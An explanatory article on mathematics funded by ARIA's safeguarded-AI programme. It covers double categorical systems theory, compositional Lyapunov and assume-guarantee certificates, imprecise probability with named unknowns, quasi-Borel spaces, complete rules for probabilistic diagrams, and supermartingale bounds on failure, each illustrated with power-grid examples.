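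A double category has two kinds of arrow, called loose and tight. It also has squares, each bounded by two loose arrows and two tight ones.

| Element | Meaning | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An interface | One number out, one number in |
| Loose arrow | A wiring or a system | Each region's output feeds the other; the first region |
| Tight arrow | A map between interfaces | A change of units |
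| Square | A map between wirings or between systems | Averaging the two towns |

Libkind and Myers add a blank object so that a system can be treated as an arrow. A system is an arrow from the blank object to the system's interface, and a wiring is an arrow from the interfaces of the parts to the interface of the whole. Composing the two gives an arrow from the blank object to the interface of the whole, so the result is also a system.

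The squares connect the two directions. If the detailed region replaces the simple one in the two-region model, the equations become

p' = −2p + y
q' = −2q + y
y' = (p + q)/2 − 2y

Averaging p and q turns these back into the original pair of equations. Nobody has to check this separately, because the map for the first region and the identity map for the second combine along the wiring. A law called interchange ensures that the result is the same whether the modeller joins or compares first. This saves almost no work with three equations, but in a model with thousands of components, a team could replace one region with an approximation that takes less computation and know that the whole model simplifies accordingly.

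### What Baez's cospans supplied and what "operadic" adds

Myers did not invent the use of double categories for this purpose. In Baez's approach, an electrical circuit is a graph, and the modeller marks some of its nodes as terminals on the left and some as terminals on the right. This gives a structured cospan, a diagram of the form

L(a) → x ← L(b),

where x is the circuit, a and b are the sets of terminals, and L turns a bare set into a graph without edges. Two circuits join when the right terminals of one match the left terminals of the other, and the mathematician glues the graphs together there.

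Gluing determines the new graph only up to relabelling. Joining three circuits in a different order gives the same circuit with different names for the nodes, but in an ordinary category the results must be strictly equal. Treating all relabelled copies as one circuit would make them equal, but it would also make it impossible to refer to a particular node. Courser's doctoral thesis under Baez, *Open Systems* (2020), showed that structured cospans naturally form a double category. Its loose arrows need to compose only up to relabelling, and its squares are maps between circuits. Courser applied this to circuits, Petri nets and random processes.

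Structured cospans still require every system to have a left end and a right end, and they connect systems only end to end. Libkind and Myers describe a Petri net in which one place, E, has to connect with two places of another net. The modeller must give E two labels beforehand, so the design of the first net depends on what somebody later attaches to it, which is a nuisance when separate teams write the parts.

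They avoid it by borrowing from operads. An operad is a collection of operations, each with any number of inputs and one output, that plug into one another. Wirings work the same way. A diagram with five empty boxes combines five systems into one, and a whole diagram can go into a box of a larger diagram. In the operadic version, designers fix each system's single interface at the start and join systems only by wiring. Earlier operadic theories either had no maps between systems or allowed them only between systems with identical interfaces. Courser's theory had the maps but didn't treat wirings as separate objects. Libkind and Myers combine the maps with operadic wiring, and the word "double" refers to the added maps.

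They also show how to repackage any theory of structured cospans in this form. A system becomes a cospan whose left end is empty and whose right end is the interface, and a cospan between interfaces becomes a wiring. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, obtains this action of wirings on systems by restricting the double category of cospans. Baez and Courser's construction is therefore a special case of the newer one. The name does not quite fit the 2025 paper, because Libkind and Myers work with a closely related structure, modules over double categories, and leave its exact relation to double operads as a conjecture.

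The paper's general constructions, which Libkind and Myers call doctrines, are probably its most useful part for programmers. If a user supplies a category of diagrams that can be glued, or a type of state change such as "next state" or "rate of change", the construction returns a complete systems theory with its wirings and maps. This uniformity makes it more plausible that programmers can build storage and proof rules only once, as ARIA hoped. Topos is putting ideas from the theory into CatColab.

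### Systems that behave at random

ARIA also wanted bounds on probabilities, and chance makes trajectories harder to define. Myers's earlier manuscript on the theory had examples of random systems, but its trajectories did not work properly for them. Wang set out to fix this in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025). Wang, a mathematician at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, received feedback from Myers and used graphs to represent time, as Lynch had suggested.

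Two safety switches can each be open with probability one half at every second and still behave differently over time. If the first switch's state is chosen independently each second, the probability that it stays open for ten seconds in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the second switch's state is chosen at random once and never changes, the probability is 1 in 2. A trajectory that records only the distribution at each moment is the same for both switches. Wang's trajectories instead record joint distributions, the probabilities of whole sequences of states up to each time.

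In his main theorem, Wang takes any Markov category with conditionals and any directed graph without loops, and constructs a systems theory that contains the random systems and trajectories he wants. A Markov category is an abstract setting for probability in which the arrows are random processes, and "with conditionals" means that conditional probabilities always exist. Finite probability distributions meet this requirement, and so do the usual continuous ones. The graph represents time. The rule that updates a state must be deterministic once its inputs are known, so the modeller must name each source of randomness and treat it as an extra input.

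When two random systems meet at an interface, their separate trajectories don't determine how they are correlated. Wang fills the gap with an assumption of conditional independence. If s stands for the state inside a system, i for what passes through its interface and e for what lies outside, then

P(s, i, e) = P(s, i) × P(i, e) / P(i).

This assumes that the inside and the outside have nothing in common except what passes through the interface. The assumption is false for two grid regions in the path of the same storm, unless the model includes the storm as a component connected to both. Stating the assumption explicitly helps engineers, because hidden correlations of this kind can make a joint failure much more likely than the separate models imply.

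The joint distribution that the theory assigns to a composite system up to one time need not agree with the one it assigns up to the next, and Wang says there are simple counterexamples. He expects the trajectories that people use in practice to be consistent but has no general condition that guarantees it. Without one, a bound on the probability of failure over many steps needs a separate check whenever the system consists of random parts. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) has since returned to the subject. Wang also shows how to name choices that have no probabilities, which connects his theory to work on sets of distributions. He calls the use of such modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical at this stage".

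### Assumptions and guarantees

A model built from parts is useful for safety only if proofs about the parts can also be combined. Few parts are safe in every environment, so each proof has to include explicit assumptions about that environment. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli turned this idea into a method called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds as long as the assumption does.

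Dalrymple's programme funded Capucci to classify the many logics in which people reason about systems and to make them work together. Capucci wanted to know how such a logic should treat both directions of a double category, the joining of systems and the maps between them. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) give an answer for one type of requirement, that a system that starts in a safe state must remain in safe states.

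Let φ say which states are safe, α which inputs the component assumes, and γ which outputs it guarantees. A Moore machine has a certificate if

φ(s) and α(a) together imply φ(u(s, a)), and
φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

For example, let a region's error in the next second be half its present error plus a quarter of its input. Call the region safe if its error is between −1 and 1, and assume its input is between −2 and 2. The next error is then at most 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in size, so the region stays safe. If each of two such regions takes the other's error as its input, each one's guarantee, an error of at most 1 in size, is stricter than the other's assumption, an input of at most 2, so the pair stays safe.

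The argument is sound, though it looks circular because each region relies on the other. Each region's guarantee about the next second depends only on what the other has delivered in the present one. If both start safe, the proof shows that they stay safe, one second at a time.

Capucci and Myers prove two rules. Under the rule for joining, the whole has a certificate if every part has one and the wiring passes a check. The check is that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole and, together with whatever is guaranteed about the outside world, imply the parts' assumptions. Under the rule for comparing, if a map leads from a detailed system to a simple one with a certificate, the detailed system inherits the certificate. In the example of the two towns, a proof that the simple region's error stays within limits also proves that the towns' average error does.

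Capucci and Myers use category theory to derive both rules from the construction itself. They noticed that the two lines of the certificate have almost the same form as the two functions of a Moore machine. A machine with a certificate is a machine in another category, whose objects are sets with some elements marked as safe. Wirings with certificates are likewise wirings in that category, so the rule for joining is the composition of lenses there. They prove a general theorem: anyone who describes how to mark safe elements for a new type of system, and checks some conditions on that description, gets both rules without further proof. The theorem covers machines with several possible next states and machines with random ones, though they leave detailed work on random systems that hide part of their state for later.

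The rules reduce rework for engineers, as ARIA wanted certificates to do. A replacement component has to meet only the old component's assumption and guarantee, and if only the wiring changes, only the wiring has to be checked again. The rules don't help engineers find the right assumptions.

### From safe states to stability

Grid operators want the frequency to stay within a band and to return to normal after a disturbance. Engineers usually prove the latter with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. V behaves like the energy of a swing with friction, and engineers can use it to show that the system settles down without solving the system's equations.

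A component with an input can't promise to settle while something keeps pushing it. Control theorists therefore use input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. It requires that small inputs cause only small deviations and that the system returns to rest once the inputs stop. Capucci and Myers express this as a certificate with numbers in place of true and false:

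V' + V ≤ α(a) + λ(V).

α(a) limits how strongly an input a can affect the system. The function λ, called the slack, measures how much of the natural decay is used up. The certificate proves stability only if V − λ(V) grows without limit as V does, so that some decay is left at every size of error.

When systems are joined, the wiring has its own slack κ. Applying κ to the sum of the parts' guarantees, then adding any contribution from outside, must give a result at least as large as the sum of the parts' assumptions. The slacks of the wiring and the parts are added together, and the total must pass the same test. Capucci and Myers prove that certificates compose in this way under fairly ordinary conditions: the equations are smooth enough, the system rests at a known point when its inputs are zero, and the assumption at the outer interface depends only on the outside input.

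The rule for comparing needs more care here than it did for safe states. Suppose the two towns react against each other, so that

p' = −2p + a + 3(p − q)
q' = −2q + a − 3(p − q).

Their average still obeys x' = −2x + a exactly, and x² is a good Lyapunov function for that equation. But the difference between the towns grows at a rate of 4 per second, so the region is unstable even though its average is stable. The inherited function, ((p + q)/2)², is zero whenever q = −p, so it isn't a Lyapunov function for the towns. For stability, Capucci and Myers call for maps that send only the resting point to the resting point, which rules out the averaging map. An engineer who proves stability on a simplified model has to make sure that the simplification doesn't hide an instability.

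### Two regions that are stable alone and unstable together

The two-region grid model shows how the rule for joining works in numbers. Start with c = 1:

x' = −2x + y
y' = x − 2y

Take x² for the first region and y² for the second. The rate of change of x² is 2x times x', so

(x²)' = −4x² + 2xy ≤ −3x² + y²,

because 2xy is never more than x² + y². In the same way, (y²)' ≤ −3y² + x². Adding the two bounds for V = x² + y² gives

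V' ≤ −2x² − 2y² = −2V.

V therefore falls to less than a seventh of its value every second, and the whole system is stable.

If c rises from 1 to 3, each region is still stable on its own. With its neighbour at rest, the first region follows x' = −2x and returns to normal as quickly as before. But if both regions start with the same error, then x' = −2x + 3x = x, and the errors grow by a factor of about 148 in five seconds, which testing each region separately would not reveal.

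The certificates do reveal it. For the first region with coupling c and input a,

(x²)' + x² = −3x² + 2cxa ≤ (c²/3)a².

The inequality holds because the right side minus the left is 3(x − ca/3)², which can't be negative. The region thus has a valid certificate with no slack, whatever the value of c, and so does its neighbour. The failure can only come from the wiring. It sets each region's input to the other's error, so the assumptions add up to (c²/3)(x² + y²), while the guarantees add up to x² + y². As there is no input from outside, the wiring needs a slack of c²/3 times V, and the certificate for the whole becomes

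V' ≤ −(1 − c²/3)V.

With c = 1, the slack is one third of V. Two thirds of the decay remains, so the pair passes. With c = 3, the slack is three times V, which leaves no decay, so the certificate no longer proves stability.

The test can also reject a safe system. It rejects this pair once c reaches √3, or about 1.73, although the pair is stable up to c = 2. This happens because this form of certificate measures decay against V at a rate of exactly one per unit of time. If the engineer counts time in half-seconds, the same calculation gives a slack of c²/4, and the test becomes exact for this pair. In larger systems nobody will know the exact limit, and a failed test may mean only that the engineer should look for a better Lyapunov function.

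### How much of this is new

Control engineers would recognise this result as a small-gain condition, versions of which they have used since the 1960s. With a constant input of 1, each region settles at an error of c/2, so a disturbance that travels once around the loop comes back multiplied by c²/4. The pair is stable if that number is below 1. Capucci and Myers illustrate their rule with stable systems in a chain, an example they take from a survey by Sontag. They present no system that older methods had failed to prove stable.

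Capucci told Baez that much of the category theorists' work was "putting together already existing things". His examples included Courser and Baez's approach to joining systems, which he said now appeared in a "newfangled" double operadic form.

The Lyapunov case also gives some reason to doubt that the framework is universal. Capucci and Myers's general theorem yields both rules automatically for Moore machines, but it does not cover Lyapunov functions. The lens construction does not allow slack, and without slack too few systems would compose. They had to build the double category for Lyapunov functions by hand, and it only resembles the general one. If other kinds of certificate also need their own constructions, programmers will save less work than the theory suggests.

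Other mathematicians have made Lyapunov theory categorical without this machinery. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) list the axioms a category must satisfy for Lyapunov's method to work in it, and prove that a generalised Lyapunov function exists exactly when a system is stable. The sequel, *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025), extends this from trajectories to the equations that generate them, and admits that such minimal axioms leave out many natural ideas of the classical theory. Both papers concern when a Lyapunov function exists, while Capucci and Myers ask what happens to one when its system becomes part of a larger system. Their question matters more to a programme that wants separate teams to build one model.

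On that question the framework does more than rename things, because a certificate for a wired pair has the same form as one for a single region. Engineers can therefore put the pair into a larger diagram and repeat the process. The same two rules apply to a discrete digital controller and a generator described by continuous equations, though the proofs of the rules differ. This gives programmers a common design for tools that handle many kinds of model, which ARIA's money was meant to fund, but it offers little to a control engineer with one system to stabilise.

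Connecting a Petri net to a differential equation still takes extra work, because each has its own systems theory with its own interfaces and wirings. The constructions of Libkind and Myers turn a translation between the underlying mathematics into a translation between systems theories, but someone has to supply the first translation and decide what it should preserve. The engineer still has to find each Lyapunov function, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work.

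They next aim to handle requirements about whole histories, such as a rule that the frequency must return to its band after every disturbance. They plan to use supermartingales, the counterparts of Lyapunov functions for random systems. They thank colleagues for discussions, including Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, whose team ARIA funds to develop supermartingale certificates.

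## Uncertainty that a single probability cannot express

ARIA's modelling language has to represent both ordinary probabilities and ranges without probabilities, such as the one for the home battery's response time, and still give correct bounds after people join many parts. In his report on the Birmingham meeting of March 2024, Dalrymple called "imprecise reachability probabilities" the most critical feature that the programme's models had to capture. A reachability probability is the chance that a system gets into a certain state, such as a blackout. It is imprecise if it is known only to lie between two numbers.

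### Sets of distributions

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known example of such uncertainty in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single probability distribution can justify this preference, because red has a probability of 1/3, and if green and blue were both less likely than that, the three probabilities would add up to less than 1.

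Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, start from this urn. Sam Staton leads ARIA's project on categorical probability at Oxford, and Jack Liell-Cock belongs to his team. They describe the urn by a credal set, a set of distributions that contains its own boundary and every mixture of its members. It consists of all the distributions

(red, green, blue) = (1/3, q, 2/3 − q), with q between 0 and 2/3.

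A credal set K gives each event A two probabilities:

lower P(A) = the smallest p(A) among the distributions p in K,
upper P(A) = the largest p(A) among them.

Green has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. For red, both are 1/3. The probability of "green or blue" is exactly 2/3, but the separate bounds for green and blue don't determine it. Software that stores only two numbers for each event therefore loses information. Averages also have lower and upper values, and *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) includes the standard result that the lower averages of all quantities determine the credal set.

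In these terms, ARIA's guarantee is a limit on the upper probability of harm. The engineers' class of models need not contain mixtures, but adding them does not change this upper probability, because a mixture's probability of harm lies between those of the models it combines.

For a small model, the bounds are easy to compute. In one of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples, a robot has time for only two moves, and both must succeed for it to reach its goal. Each move has an unknown probability of success between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability of each outcome depends linearly on each of these two probabilities, so the extremes occur at the ends of the ranges, and checking four combinations is enough. The robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81, and finishes halfway with a probability between 0.18 and 0.48.

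### Why the order of steps matters

Joining such models is harder. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and an unknown process picks heads or tails. If the process picks heads with probability q without seeing the coin, the chance that the two match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. If it picks after seeing the coin, it can copy the result, pick the opposite, or do each some of the time, so the chance of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

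*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a logic for programs that face an adversary. In cryptography, an attacker who has seen the coin is more dangerous than one who hasn't, so a sound logic has to treat the two orders differently. Noam Zilberstein and his co-author Alexandra Silva were on one of ARIA's theory teams.

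Much of the ignorance in an engineering model is instead about fixed facts that nobody has measured. A battery's response time, for example, doesn't change in reaction to the weather. The usual method of chaining program steps doesn't account for this. It combines each distribution that the first step allows with a separate choice, for every outcome, from the second step's credal set. A fixed but unknown value can therefore vary with earlier outcomes, as if an opponent who had seen them were choosing it.

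The resulting bounds can be needlessly wide. Suppose the day is windy or calm with probability 1/2 each, and nobody knows whether the home batteries are in automatic mode. If they are, supply matches demand in any weather. If they aren't, a windy day leaves a surplus of 10 megawatts and a calm day a shortage of 10. The average imbalance is zero in both cases. But if the software takes the weather first and then lets the mode vary, it also allows for batteries that are in automatic mode only on calm days or only on windy days. The first case gives an average surplus of 5 megawatts, and the second an average shortage of 5. The bounds widen from exactly 0 to between −5 and 5, although the engineers know as much as before.

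This is Liell-Cock and Staton's main example with megawatts in place of coloured balls. Both methods give the same bounds on the chance of each separate outcome, but the usual method loses the connection between the surplus on windy days and the shortage on calm ones. In a model with many parts, such losses could add up until a safe system fails its test.

### How ignorance can turn into a fair coin

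The problem also affects the string diagrams on which ARIA's plan relies. Two boxes side by side in a diagram have no order, so the diagram has a definite meaning only if the order of the steps they represent makes no difference. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) sets out a known argument that things go badly wrong if a language designer simply adds a rule that independent steps can always be swapped.

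Write t + u for "toss a fair coin, then do t or u", and t ⊕ u for "do t or u, nobody knows which". Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)
= (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)
= (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)
= t + u.

The first line holds because tossing a coin between two copies of the same thing has no effect. The second holds if an unknown choice between t and u is the same as one between u and t. The third swaps the order of the coin toss and the unknown choice. In the last, u + t equals t + u because the coin is fair, and an unknown choice between two copies of the same thing has no effect. Each step seems reasonable alone, but together they make an unknown choice equivalent to a fair coin toss. In a language with all these rules, a battery in an unknown mode would be indistinguishable from one that changes mode at random.

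Earlier researchers avoided this result by giving up one of the rules. The usual method, for example, gives up free reordering. Liell-Cock and Staton wanted to keep the rules that programmers and users of diagrams rely on. These rules allow people to reorder independent steps, remove a step whose result is never used, and move a step in front of an "if" when both branches begin with it.

### Naming the unknowns

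They solve this by giving every unknown choice a name. Choices always have the same answer if they share a name and are unrelated otherwise. Exchanging t and u now requires reversing the answers attached to the name, so the second line of the argument no longer holds as it stands.

In the battery example, the engineer names the mode *a* and uses that name in both kinds of weather. The average imbalance is then exactly zero, whether the program reads the weather or the mode first. If windy and calm days use different makes of battery, the engineer writes *a*₁ and *a*₂ instead and gets the range from −5 to 5, which is now correct.

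Names also distinguish a process that can see the coin from one that can't. The first needs two names, one for its pick after heads and one for its pick after tails, while the second needs only one.

| Pick after heads | Pick after tails | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 |

With one name, only the first two rows are possible, and the chance is exactly 1/2. With two names, all four are possible, and mixing them gives every value from 0 to 1. The model now includes the information available to the process, which no longer depends on the order in which the steps are written.

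Mathematically, a program with a set A of named yes-or-no unknowns and possible results X is a function

{yes, no}^A → distributions on X.

It assigns one ordinary distribution to each combination of answers. To recover the credal set, take all mixtures of these distributions.

In programming theory, a monad is a way to chain steps that have a side effect, such as making a random choice. A graded monad also attaches a label to every program and has a rule for combining labels. Liell-Cock and Staton label each program with the set of names it uses. When a programmer chains two programs, the result carries the names of both. If the two programs use the same name for different things, the programmer must first change that name in one of them.

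Liell-Cock and Staton build the same theory in the language of Markov categories, the abstract setting for probability that Wang used for random systems. In the diagrams of a Markov category, any wire can split, which copies its value, or end, which discards it. Discarding the output of a process has the same effect as never running it. Copying the result of one coin toss gives two equal results, while tossing twice may not, and this difference distinguishes random processes from deterministic ones. In the simplest example, each wire carries one of finitely many values, each box is a table of probabilities, and connecting boxes multiplies their tables as matrices. Liell-Cock and Staton add names to the boxes and prove that all the rules they wanted hold in the result.

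Staton had already given a short talk on the idea in Birmingham. Dalrymple recorded that the participants found named unknowns promising but didn't yet know how to implement the names, which programs to treat as equal, or whether the approach would help in practice. The paper appeared two months later and deals mainly with the first two questions.

### What the theorems say

Let R(f) be what remains of a program f when somebody forgets its names and keeps only the credal sets. The main theorem says that for a program f followed by a program g,

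R(g after f) ⊆ R(g) after R(f).

On the left, the modeller chains the programs with their names and forgets the names at the end, while on the right the modeller forgets them at every step. The left side is never larger, so its bounds are at least as tight. Without names, an unknown in the second program may take a different value for each result of the first. Taking the same value every time is one of those possibilities, so the unnamed version allows everything the named version allows.

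Two programs can have the same credal set and still count as different because their names differ. Liell-Cock and Staton prove in a second theorem that simplifying the theory by treating more programs as equal would require either equating programs with different credal sets or giving up some of the rules for joining programs.

The tighter bounds are valid only if the extra information is true. If a thermostat switches the batteries to automatic mode whenever the wind drops, then using a single shared name for the mode is a mistake, and the model gives an average imbalance of zero when the true figure is a surplus of 5 megawatts. The usual method gives looser bounds, but they cover this case. An auditor of a world model would have to check the names as carefully as the numbers, because a mistaken shared name makes a system look safer than it is.

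The 2024 theory also covers only programs with finitely many possible results. It doesn't allow functions as values or loops that can generate an unlimited number of unknowns. Each unknown draw is used up once a program has made it, so the theory can't express how repeated observations would narrow down an unknown proportion. Vanessa Kosoy's team, also funded by ARIA, studies learning with sets of distributions.

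### A library that computes the bounds

By August 2026 Liell-Cock and Staton had turned the theory into a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. A programmer writes a model with ordinary coins and unknown coins, and Haskell's type checker rejects the program if two of its parts accidentally use the same name.

The library translates the model into a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart of yes-or-no questions that existing probabilistic languages also use. An ordinary coin becomes a question with a fixed weight for each answer, such as 1/2, while an unknown coin's weights are left unspecified until the calculation. The rest of the translation is the same, so the method could be added to existing tools for discrete models with little effort.

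One demonstration is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides a goat, and the contestant may switch. The usual solution assumes that the host picks at random when he has two goats to reveal. Without this assumption, the library still computes a probability of exactly 2/3 that switching wins. In another example, one of two children comes from an alien species whose birth statistics nobody knows. If at least one of the two is a boy, the probability that both are boys is between 0 and 1/2. The library updates each extreme case separately on the evidence and reports the range.

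Computing exact bounds takes much longer as the number of unknowns grows. With k unknown coins, the library makes 2^k passes through the diagram, or about a million for 20 coins. No method is likely to avoid such growth in every case, because computing these bounds exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. The library therefore offers two faster methods. One starts with each unknown number in the middle of its range and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whichever direction makes the result worse. In a test with larger versions of Ellsberg's urn, it remained accurate for up to nine colours. It can't support a safety guarantee, because it may stop before it reaches the true worst case.

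The other method is fast because it does the whole calculation in a single pass, using ranges instead of numbers. Its bounds always contain the true ones, so they are safe to use. But it treats every appearance of a name as a separate unknown, which loses the connections that the names were meant to preserve. In the example with the coloured balls, it again returns the range from −5 to 5 instead of 0. A large world model with many shared unknowns would need a better method, and other ARIA teams are working on bounding failure with certificates instead of enumeration.

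### Probability over functions

Some models need probabilities over functions. An engineer may be unsure about the whole curve that relates temperature to demand, or a program may return a randomly chosen controller, which is a function from measurements to actions. Standard probability theory starts from a collection of events and assigns a probability to each. In 1961 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that this approach fails for the set of all measurable functions on the real line, which include practically every function anyone would write down. No collection of events on that set guarantees that applying a random function to a random input gives an output with well-defined probabilities.

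In 2017 Chris Heunen, Ohad Kammar, Sam Staton and Hongseok Yang proposed quasi-Borel spaces to get around this. Their definition starts from random values instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X, which are the permitted ways of turning a random number into a random element of X. The collection must contain every constant function, every function made by applying a permitted function after an ordinary change to the random number, and every function pieced together from permitted functions on separate regions of the line.

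A distribution on X is then a permitted function together with an ordinary distribution on the real numbers. For example, draw a number r from a bell curve and return the function

demand = r × temperature.

This is a random function, and the definition handles it as easily as a random number. A map from X to Y is admissible if it turns permitted functions for X into permitted functions for Y. The admissible maps from X to Y themselves form a quasi-Borel space, so a program can take and return functions. *Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) notes that the definitions agree with standard theory on familiar spaces such as the real line, and that random processes between quasi-Borel spaces form a Markov category.

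Dalrymple funded Kammar's team in Edinburgh to build a modelling calculus on these spaces, with a machine-checkable syntax that could be kept under version control. Other teams were to embed their own languages in the calculus, or embed the calculus in their languages, and the project description gives imprecise probability as an example. ARIA now labels the project "closed".

Quasi-Borel spaces themselves are in regular use. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses them to define the meaning of a probabilistic programming language. *NeSyCat* (2026), on combining logic with probability and machine learning, compares a range of mathematical settings and finds that only quasi-Borel spaces support both continuous distributions and logic that can refer to functions. These papers are evidence for the choice of foundation but not for what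 ARIA's grant added, because the spaces predate the grant by seven years.

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses standard spaces rather than more general ones because it aims for an explicit formula that sampling software can use directly to update a model after an exact observation. It describes work on quasi-Borel spaces as complementary.

### Complete rules for probabilistic diagrams

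Engineers often want to replace part of a model with a simpler part that behaves identically. Fabio Zanasi's project at University College London looks for rules for proving such replacements correct within the diagrams. A set of rules is sound if applying them never changes a diagram's meaning, and complete if they can turn any diagram into any other with the same meaning.

*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024), by Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues including Zanasi and Silva, gives a sound and complete set of axioms for the equivalence of programs whose values are all yes or no. Its diagrams of these programs look like electronic circuits, with gates for "and" and "not", gates that copy or discard a value, and a gate that outputs "yes" with a fixed probability. Another gate lets a program take evidence into account by keeping only the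 runs in which the gate's two inputs agree.

The rules can be applied to the mathematician John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice, starts again if the results match, and keeps the first result if they differ. Heads then tails has probability p(1 − p), as does tails then heads, so the outcome is fair. The circuit for this procedure therefore has the same meaning as a single gate with probability 1/2, and because the rules are complete, a chain of redrawings leads from one to the other. A small program could check each step, so the chain would serve as a proof certificate. However, the chain may be long or slow to find, and the rules concern exact equality, whereas engineers usually simplify by approximation.

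With ARIA's support, Sarkis and Zanasi extended the rules to ignorance in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025). They took Liell-Cock and Staton's theory as their model and drew the unknowns as extra wires that enter a box from below. They needed only one new gate, which outputs an unknown yes or no. Its main new rule is that discarding its output is the same as never using it. Completeness follows from a general theorem that combines complete rules for ordinary diagrams with complete rules for the extra wires.

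They illustrate the language with a riddle. If all we know about a family with two children is that at least one is a girl, the chance that both are girls is 1/3. Suppose instead that we meet one of the children, a girl, but have no idea why we met that child and not the other. The diagram represents which child we met as a wire whose value is unknown. The chance that both are girls is 1/2 for either value, so our ignorance doesn't affect the answer.

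The same method works for some continuous quantities. In the extended version of their paper, Sarkis and Zanasi use it to give a new proof that a set of rules published in 2026 is complete for processes that apply a linear function and add noise from a bell curve. They draw the noise as extra wires, and two diagrams count as the same process if they differ only in how they divide up the noise. They also use extra wires for interventions, so one diagram can represent both what usually happens when people smoke and what would happen if somebody made them smoke or stop.

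Paweł Sobociński's project in Tallinn combines Markov categories with a way of drawing first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", so that engineers could draw a model of a system and the requirements for that system in the same notation. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) develops a general theory of random processes that may fail to produce a result, as happens when a program rules out runs that contradict the evidence.

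### How far the approaches have come together

Sarkis and Zanasi have partly combined the Oxford and London work. Their language combines chance, ignorance and evidence, and its independent steps can be reordered. But it has no names for unknowns, so every unknown gate introduces a new one. An engineer who wants the battery mode to be the same in windy and calm weather therefore has to create it once, before the program checks the weather, and pass it to both branches.

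The rule for moving a shared step out of an if-then-else also fails. In Sarkis and Zanasi's diagrams, an if-then-else runs both branches and selects one of the outputs, so an unknown that occurs in both branches counts twice. Liell-Cock and Staton avoid this with a separate operation for alternatives of which only one takes place. They can use it because they allow any finite number of values on a wire, while Sarkis and Zanasi require a power of two. When Sarkis and Zanasi wrote, nobody had a complete set of rules for the general case. Tape diagrams, the subject of *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams* (2026) and *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (2026), are a natural candidate for providing one because they can draw alternatives as well as parallel processes.

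Quasi-Borel spaces are still less connected to the other two. In 2024 Liell-Cock and Staton suggested them only as a possible way to add functions to their theory, since both approaches describe randomness through functions from a source of random or unknown values. Their 2026 library still handles only discrete models, and they list continuous distributions as a future challenge. To use it for the grid, an engineer has to divide wind speeds into bands and write any unknown curve as a finite list of alternatives.

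## Certificates that bound the probability of failure

Liell-Cock and Staton's library gets exact bounds by working through the cases, and each new unknown doubles the work. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham and Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford lead ARIA projects that avoid listing cases by looking for a function that gives every state of a system a number, roughly a measure of how dangerous that state is. If the number never rises on average, its starting value gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, however many states the system has and however long it runs.

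### A bound for a random walk

Suppose an electricity grid has three unrepaired faults. Each hour either a new fault appears, with probability 1/3, or engineers repair one, with probability 2/3. The danger is over if the number of faults falls to 0, but the grid shuts down if the number reaches 10. The operator wants to know the probability of a shutdown.

Give a grid with x faults the value V(x) = 2^x. Within an hour this value either doubles or halves, so its expected next value is

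1/3 × 2^(x+1) + 2/3 × 2^(x−1) = (2/3 + 1/3) × 2^x = 2^x.

V therefore stays the same on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is a supermartingale, and V just qualifies. If the operator stops counting once the faults reach 0 or 10, the expected value of V remains at its starting value, 2^3 = 8, for as long as anyone waits. V is never negative, and after a shutdown it equals 2^10 = 1,024. If p is the probability of a shutdown, then shutdowns alone contribute 1,024p to the expected value, so

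1,024p ≤ 8, and p ≤ 8/1,024, or about 0.78 per cent.

In this small example we can also find the exact probability of failure, p. The walk ends at 0 or 10 with probability 1, where V is 1 or 1,024, so 8 = 1,024p + (1 − p). This gives p = 7/1,023, or about 0.68 per cent. The bound is slightly too high because it uses V = 0 for a safe ending instead of V = 1.

Dividing V by 1,024 puts it in the general form that Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use. A supermartingale certificate is a function V that meets three conditions:

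The function V is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every failure state, and its expected next value is at most V(s) in every state s that is not a failure.

The probability that the system ever fails is then at most V's value at the start.

Many functions may meet these conditions for the same system, and all of them give valid bounds, though some bounds are looser than others. The function x/10 is also a certificate for the grid, since the number of faults falls by 1/3 an hour on average, but it only bounds the probability of a shutdown at 30 per cent. The function (2^x − 1)/1,023 gives the exact probability.

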